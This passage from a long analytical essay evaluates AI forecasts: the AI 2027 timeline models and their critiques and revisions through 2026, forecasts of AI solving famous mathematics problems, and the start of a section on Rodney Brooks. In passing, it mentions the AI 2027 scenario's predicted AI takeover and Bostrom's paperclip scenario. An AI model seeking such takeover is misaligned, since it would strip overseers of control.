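The simpler of the two models in the timelines supplement extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete. It estimates when the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, will be long enough for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the coding for AI research much faster and more cheaply than people can. Lifland thought this would take a horizon of ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought six weeks would be enough.

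The horizon started at 15 minutes in the spring of 2025, and the central estimate for its first doubling was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every later doubling would also take 4.5 months, a 45% chance that each would be shorter than the last, and a 10% chance that growth would slow down. In the version with shrinking doublings, each takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

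4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

The table applies both versions to the two thresholds, counting a working month as 167 hours. It leaves out the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

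| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (about 250 hours) | 10.0 | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| Ten years (about 20,000 hours) | 16.3 | May 2031 | May 2028 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which delays the forecast date by more than two years if doubling times stay constant, but by only about eight months if they shrink.

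The forecast date depends far more on the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, in October 2032, and if each is 15% shorter, after 30 months, in October 2027. Nobody had measured this percentage, and the original model used exactly 10% in every run where doubling times shrank.

Lifland has a reasonable argument for some shrinkage in the doubling time. He expects an AI will eventually be better than the best human at every task, however long. Its success rate would not fall to 80% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point. He also thinks moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks, since anyone who can manage a century-long project already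 knows how to plan and correct mistakes.

But this doesn't show when the speed-up will begin or how strong it will be. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why the horizon should go to infinity in 2027 and not, say, 2053. Lifland replied that this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the rate mostly by judging how much easier some jumps seemed than others, with some weight on how well the curve fitted past data.

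### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines supplement after reading its code. One objection was that the shrinking curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. If AI in April 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 more doublings to reach 15 minutes. With the model's central numbers, those extra doublings would delay Jurkovic's six-week threshold by only 15 months, to the end of 2028. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the team's simulation, which also includes the other growth curves, and the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

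The model's forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on what AI can do today. Titotal accepted that the curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for choosing it over other curves that grow faster than exponentially.

The data couldn't provide that evidence. METR's chart had 11 points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. One, the type the team used, gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in the same year. Titotal then drew six more curves, each defensible if some points were given more weight than others. Their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

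Titotal also found differences between the supplement and the code. The team preferred a more complicated model that began with RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation didn't use this result. Instead, it used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. (Titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in one of the supplement's tables.)

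The "exponential" version of the model wasn't exponential, because the code also included a speedup in research from AI. The graph that the team shared publicly to illustrate its forecast hadn't been produced by either model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the models used 10%.

### What the team corrected and what it kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the mistakes, and agreed that the graph didn't represent a typical run of the model. They dropped one argument for accelerating growth, which relied on companies releasing models sooner after training. Titotal had shown that earlier releases would, if anything, make the underlying growth slower than it looked. They also promised to explain the "exponential" case and the chosen RE-Bench dates more clearly. Lifland had already begun to allow for uncertainty in the 10%.

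The forecasters didn't accept that these faults undermined their conclusion. They argued that nobody had enough data to test every part of such a model, and that leaving out an important influence because nobody has measured it is also a mistake. They said that someone who rejected shrinking doubling times but accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. The revised model gave about 25% to 40%. They considered it the least bad model available and invited others to build a better one.

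Publishing the code helped, because titotal could not have found these errors without it. But calling a model "least bad" is a weak recommendation if all the available models are bad. The model was useful for making the team's assumptions explicit and showing what followed from them. However, it provided much less independent support for 2027 than its graphs and simulations made it appear, because the team's own judgements affected the date most.

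### Later dates in December 2025

The team replaced the model in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers this easier to reach than the old milestone, the superhuman coder, so the forecast for an equally difficult milestone moved back even further.

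The technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, gives headline dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates came from Lifland's settings, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, who expected both sooner. AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* had also exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians.

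By November, Kokotajlo was publicly giving later dates, which pleased the critics. That month, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the *Guardian* that many other people had also moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

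### Marking the scenario's first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by February 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. The table shows two of the successes and two of the failures.

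| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | A central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Whether the time-horizon forecast counts as a success depends on which prediction is graded. Against the faulty graph that titotal had criticised, the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the predicted pace. Most people had seen that graph and not the model's central run, so a strict grader could fairly call the forecast a failure.

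AI's contribution to research also lagged behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. This miss is more serious than the one on valuation because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. The scenario places the takeoff in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected companies to find it harder to keep adding computing power and staff.

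By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%. All these figures are rough, because they average very different things and the team assessed its own predictions. Counting each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category had already given 75% in February. But AI 2027, unlike most scenarios, made enough definite predictions for others to repeat the assessment.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

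In April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. The measured time horizons of new models had kept growing at the fast rate of 2024 and 2025, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a personal judgment he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months.

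In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of estimating the date. They were unhappy with time horizons because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One new method used AI companies' revenue. The other, which they liked best, used "coding uplift", how many times faster programmers work with AI.

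Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2 and would be about 20 when the automated coder arrived. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method uses uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That requires log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, which at his estimate of five months each would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates in the full model, and this made him somewhat more confident. He says he chose his inputs without working out the results. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters. Lifland admits that he looked at the results of the simple calculation above before he chose his inputs for uplift.

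The team also checked the scenario's predictions again and found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate than those for earlier periods. The scenario had predicted that China would combine its AI companies into one national effort, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this had apparently not happened.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
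|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 | Less help expected from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | Automated coder in January 2030 | New methods using uplift and revenue |
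| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

### The surprise of November 2026

The last row shows the most dramatic change, because the milestone is harder and the date is earlier. The milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

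The team's biggest reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become nearly twice as fast, mostly because of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. On this measure, reality had been behind the scenario in February but was now about five months ahead. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%.

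The team then extended the recent trends in several ways, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. They also filtered the simulated futures from their own model, keeping only those in which AI's speed-up matched the new estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

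Keeping only the simulated futures that fit the evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, but it assumes that the model is basically sound. When an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the model may be wrong, and if so, the few futures that match the observation may be wrong too. The team looked for the cause of the model's failure but could not reach a strong conclusion.

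The observation might also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI's speed-up is at least 1.7, and a study then estimates that it is. If such a study has a 60% chance of giving so high an estimate when the speed-up is real and a 10% chance when it isn't (both numbers are invented), the forecaster's probability should rise to

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

To be much more confident than that, the forecaster has to conclude that the 4% was a mistake from the start. That may well be right, since Anthropic's staff had been reporting large gains for months. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, and outsiders can't check its analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted.

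The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reacted more cautiously. He agreed that dates should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot, so he thought a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they won't.

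Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence on the other side, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam doubted in about 2014 that AI was heading towards general intelligence, and he now calls its abilities impressive. But he finds that the length of the real research tasks AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario projected. This finding covers only four months and may not hold at Anthropic. Still, it is based on real research tasks, while METR's estimate relies mainly on tidy benchmarks, so it is a good reason not to treat the November dates as settled.

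### Responsive, or free to say anything?

The revisions can be read as reasonable responses to new evidence. The team published its reasons for each one and moved the forecast both later and earlier, and 19 months of rapid change was good reason to revise a forecast made in April 2025. But a skeptical reader may suspect that a model which has supported 2027, then the 2030s, then 2027 again could support any date.

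The table above gives considerable support to a sympathetic reading of the revisions. Those in April and November followed new measurements that anyone could have expected to matter. The complaint that fits them best is thezvi's, that the team reacted too slowly. He thought the signs of acceleration had been visible for months and that people astonished by METR's report should have revised their forecasts earlier.

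Outsiders should not rely heavily on the model's exact dates. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which rules out very little. Lifland, who helped build the model, had also moved the April 2025 version's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 because he suspected unknown errors, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

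The model made one precise prediction, about how much AI would be speeding up research in November 2026, and METR's estimate contradicted it, so the model doesn't fit every possible outcome. But the team had already revised its estimate of this speedup in December 2025, when it decided that its first model had exaggerated AI's help. The team seems to have been too optimistic about the speedup in early 2025 and too cautious by mid-2026. New measurements of how much AI helps researchers would be a better guide to the next revision than the model.

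The story has been easier to test than the model. It predicted specific scores, revenues and events for specific months, and these predictions stayed on the website while the team's median forecasts changed. The story's first year and a half gives some reason to trust the team on the speed of AI progress. It gives much less support to the predicted takeover, because nothing so far tests whether an AI would be in a position to take over or want to.

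### A forecast that officials read

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The newsletter Faster, Please! quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". The guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat (2025) had questioned about the forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that Vance read the forecast. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when the dates moved later, which suggests that he had also paid attention to the original forecast.

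Marcus thinks the story helps cause the race it warns about. It encourages investors to believe that AGI is close, which helps AI companies raise money. It also describes a contest in which a few months' lead could be decisive, which gives hawks in Washington and Beijing a reason to go faster. In November 2025 he went further and wrote that America had built its whole national policy around the idea of imminent AGI.

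He doesn't identify any decision that would have gone differently without the story. American controls on chip exports to China began in 2022, three years before the story was published, and the laboratories' leaders were already predicting AGI within five years. Vance did discuss a possible pause, but he worried that China might not join in. His worry resembles the dilemma in the story's final vote, though he could easily have thought of it without reading the story. The evidence shows that powerful people read the forecast, but not that it changed what they did.

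Kokotajlo's team presented *AI 2027* as a prediction and not a recommendation, but in their next scenario, *AI 2040*, they call for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the November update, they ask for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments delayed superintelligence because they believed the forecast, its date would turn out wrong, even if it would have been right had they done nothing.

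Since August 2026 the team has therefore forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible, and the November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This keeps a successful warning from counting as a bad prediction, but it also makes the forecast harder to judge. If companies slow down a little in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, someone will have to decide whether the slowdown was substantial enough that the forecast should not count as wrong, and the team has not named anyone to do so.

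## Forecasts of AI in mathematics and how they turned out

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to judge than the AI 2027 team's forecasts, because contest organisers publish the score needed for a gold medal and a computer can check a proof line by line. Since 2022, superforecasters, AI researchers and mathematicians have predicted when AI would reach various milestones in mathematics, and AI has now reached many of them. Most of the predicted dates were too late, and the largest survey's was too late by about 28 years.

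### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether the best short-term forecasters held particular views about long-term dangers.

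Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. One was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high-school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and three others, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

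| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. When researchers at Berkeley released it, the best models scored about 5% and a typical computer science PhD student scored about 40%, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%.

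Both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated one development, the improvement in language models that produced all four results, though the experts underestimated it less. Because the results shared this cause, they weren't independent, and multiplying their forecast probabilities overstates how unlikely the whole set was. That calculation gives a probability of 1 in 32,000 from the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 from the experts'.

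Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the resolved questions, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The participants expected machines to be removing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views about existential risk, so the AI results don't show whose views of the risk by 2100 deserve more trust.

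### Dates for the famous problems

Olympiad problems have known answers, and a talented teenager can find them in an afternoon. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven harder problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and six were still unsolved in 2025.

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem of this kind. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, 12 years after the same survey's combined date for high-level machine intelligence. Both dates could be right, since a machine might be better than every mathematician and still be unable to solve a problem that none of them had solved. But the researchers evidently thought these problems were harder than almost anything people are paid to do.

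The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts was more optimistic in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 (as AIgazine notes) and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and a quarter below 30%.

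Forecasters who gave high numbers often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Most of the forecasters who gave low numbers either didn't mention this remark or dismissed it as corporate publicity.

The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

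A stricter question on Metaculus (2024) requires an AI to solve one of the Millennium problems independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035.

A few people expected much faster progress. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted something like the advances of 2026, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. In the spring of 2026, Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* still described the predictions of what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco consensus" as exaggerated.

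Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, held a view close to Schmidt's. In late 2025 he told Live Science, for its article *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would try to solve thousands of conjectures at a time. He expected it to solve many of them, including a few famous ones.

### The results of 2026

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had not yet published, and gave AI companies a week to work on them. An OpenAI model apparently solved five and a Google DeepMind agent six. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that this was better than he had expected (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

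In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. But in August, Understanding AI noted that OpenAI had tried the Millennium problems without success, and that AI had solved only three of the 50 open problems in an Epoch AI benchmark. A cautious forecaster could still have thought the most famous problems were a long way from being solved.

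In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. The model took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October the company released the same model's solutions to 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. The average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by one of OpenAI's public models. The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics.

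The full Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala chose it as their example of a problem that needed an insight nobody could schedule. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

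djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Respondents to the December 2024 survey expected to wait about 30 years for a result that arrived in 21 months. In September 2026 the mathematician Richard Schwartz published a gloomy short story in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in June 2035. Revue21's *Maths et IA* points out that AI proved it about two months after he published the story.

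The expert panel's forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 is harder to fault, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But by September 2026 AI had also scored 94% on FrontierMath, well above the 75% the panel expected in 2030. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the panel's errors. The Metaculus question requires publication in a journal, so it could stay open for years after the event it was meant to predict.

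Schmidt's and Tao's forecasts were much closer to what happened. Tao imagined thousands of conjectures in a few years, and there were hundreds in less than one. Schmidt's success shows that critics should say which step in a forecast is wrong rather than just call it fantasy, but one correct forecast is little evidence that his other predictions about AI will come true.

### Why most forecasters were too slow

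Benjamin Todd, who was on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has explained his mistakes in detail. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had already scored about 40% by the end of 2025. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

Todd gives three reasons. The first is that AI had improved faster since 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. Forecasting the midpoint was a reasonable way to limit his error, but it matched neither trend. He could have shown the uncertainty better by giving a wide range with some probability near each trend.

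His second mistake was to misread low scores. If the number of problems AI can solve doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same step as a rise from 10% to 20%:

log₂(4/2) = log₂(20/10) = 1 doubling

If a hypothetical score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, someone who expects two more points every six months will soon be far behind. A rise from 10% to 12%, for example, is only about a quarter of a doubling.

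| Months from the start | Score if it doubles | Score if it gains two points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 8% | 6% |
| 18 | 16% | 8% |
| 24 | 32% | 10% |
| 30 | 64% | 12% |

Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%. A common solution is to track the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. On FrontierMath the best score was 2% in late November 2024, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The odds therefore rose from 0.02 to 0.69 and then to 15.7, which is about five doublings in 13 months and then about four and a half in about nine months. Three points can't establish a trend, but on this scale progress looks fairly steady, with some acceleration.

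Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the late forecasts relied on the same assumption. Although test scores were rising quickly, the forecasters assumed that the scores were weak evidence of an ability to do original research. Models did well on FrontierMath before they could solve many open problems, but this gap lasted months rather than decades.

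One reason may be that some famous problems needed fewer new ideas than people supposed. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined many things that people had already toyed with but never put together. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, finding such a combination may be closer to grind than to insight, because a machine can try far more combinations than a person. But Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof was completely different, so this explanation may not cover the most impressive case.

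The wording of the question may have misled people too. AI had to solve only one of the six remaining Millennium problems. If a forecaster thinks that each has a 5% chance of falling by a certain date, independently of the others, the chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Someone who pictures a single very hard problem will probably give a number nearer to 5%.

Forecasters also had to guess how hard companies would try. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports OpenAI's account that it used its model on the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Trends in test scores could not have predicted this rivalry. Without it, the same model might still have existed in September, but the solution might have come later.

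### Forecasters who got FrontierMath right

Some forecasts were accurate. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than AI researchers in general. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

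| Benchmark | Score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. This is evidence against the idea that people always underestimate AI.

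The FrontierMath result was partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median of 40% combined these early forecasts, which were much too low, with somewhat high ones from people who overreacted to o3. Epoch AI later ran its own tests and found that o3's best score was nearer 19%.

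Epoch AI's reviewer made the opposite mistake from Todd. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% easily by the end of the year, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. He reasoned that a model that could solve most graduate problems would score about 75%, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But these difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer using an informal argument.

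At least two things could explain the contrast with the expert panel. AI Digest's respondents were more bullish, and they were forecasting only a year ahead, so an error in the growth rate had little time to compound. Todd's forecasts suggest that a short horizon isn't enough to make a forecast accurate. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% a year before that.

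In AI Digest's group, forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect AGI late if they think the tests measure little of what AGI requires. An accurate forecast of FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence for anyone's predicted AGI date. The same forecasters were much less accurate about AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half.

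### Work that a computer can't check

For years people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that dangerously advanced AI was close. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a version of the paperclip scenario in which the AI's task is to prove the hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted to Alpöge's proof by calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary". But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model that can prove the hypothesis might struggle to plan a wedding.

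There is a good reason why mathematics might be a special case. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

and a proof checker can find the correct proof among the 299 or so failures without any human help. A model that writes 300 business plans may also produce one excellent plan, but somebody has to work out which one it is, and may not know for years. Developers can also use such checks in training, as Marcus pointed out.

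This explanation has limits. Only 127 of the 372 solutions that OpenAI released in October came with computer-checked proofs, so the model could produce many arguments without a complete formal proof. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of mistakes, none of which had computer-checked proofs. AI also did more than find counterexamples, which are often easy to check. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

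Mathematical research also involves choosing questions and building theories. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) warns that even a perfect score on its benchmark of open problems would not make AI superhuman at every part of research. After the Navier–Stokes result, more than two dozen Fields medallists complained in an open letter that companies were using famous problems as tests and might close off lines of inquiry without adding to anyone's understanding. The letter is partly about what mathematics is for, but it also identifies something the forecasts never measured. Even a correct forecast of when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis would not predict when it could choose questions or build theories.

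Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI will be less successful in fields that depend more on experiment and less on deduction. Theoretical computer science, which is almost entirely deductive, has had a similar series of major results. Results in physics are mixed. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even a good theory would have to wait for an experiment to test it. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcaster Wiblin in 2026 that he expects at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation with a leading model, plus others that a non-specialist would miss.

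According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence says AI is now transforming mathematics, software and the creative industries, which people had believed were beyond its reach. Computers can't check whether an illustration is good, so automatic checking can't be essential to AI's progress in every field. Understanding AI notes that improving AI models involves mathematical work similar to what the Riemann proof required. If so, progress in mathematics could also speed up AI research and, through it, progress on everything else.

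OpenAI could help settle part of this by listing the problems its model failed on. The model tried about 4,000 problems before the October release and failed on more than 3,600, but the company hasn't said which ones. A list would show whether the failures were just the hardest problems or had something else in common, such as needing a new theory before anyone could state the right theorem.

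## Forecasts of slow change: Rodney Brooks and AI as Normal Technology

Most forecasts about AI in mathematics were too slow, but proving a theorem doesn't require permits, factories or customers. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has long argued that people expect AI to change the rest of the world much sooner than it will. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the economy in "AI as Normal Technology". A prediction of slow change is also a forecast, so anyone who makes one has to answer the same four questions as someone who predicts AGI in 2027.

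### Brooks on mistaken predictions

Brooks (2017) listed seven habits of thought that lead people to wrong predictions about AI. Four of them matter most for AGI.

One mistake Brooks describes is to confuse performance with competence. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people eat them. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer those questions. People who heard about the caption assumed that the program knew what a person would know. Language models can now answer Brooks's Frisbee questions, but people still make the same mistake. METR recently found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests, which is a reason not to infer competence from test results.

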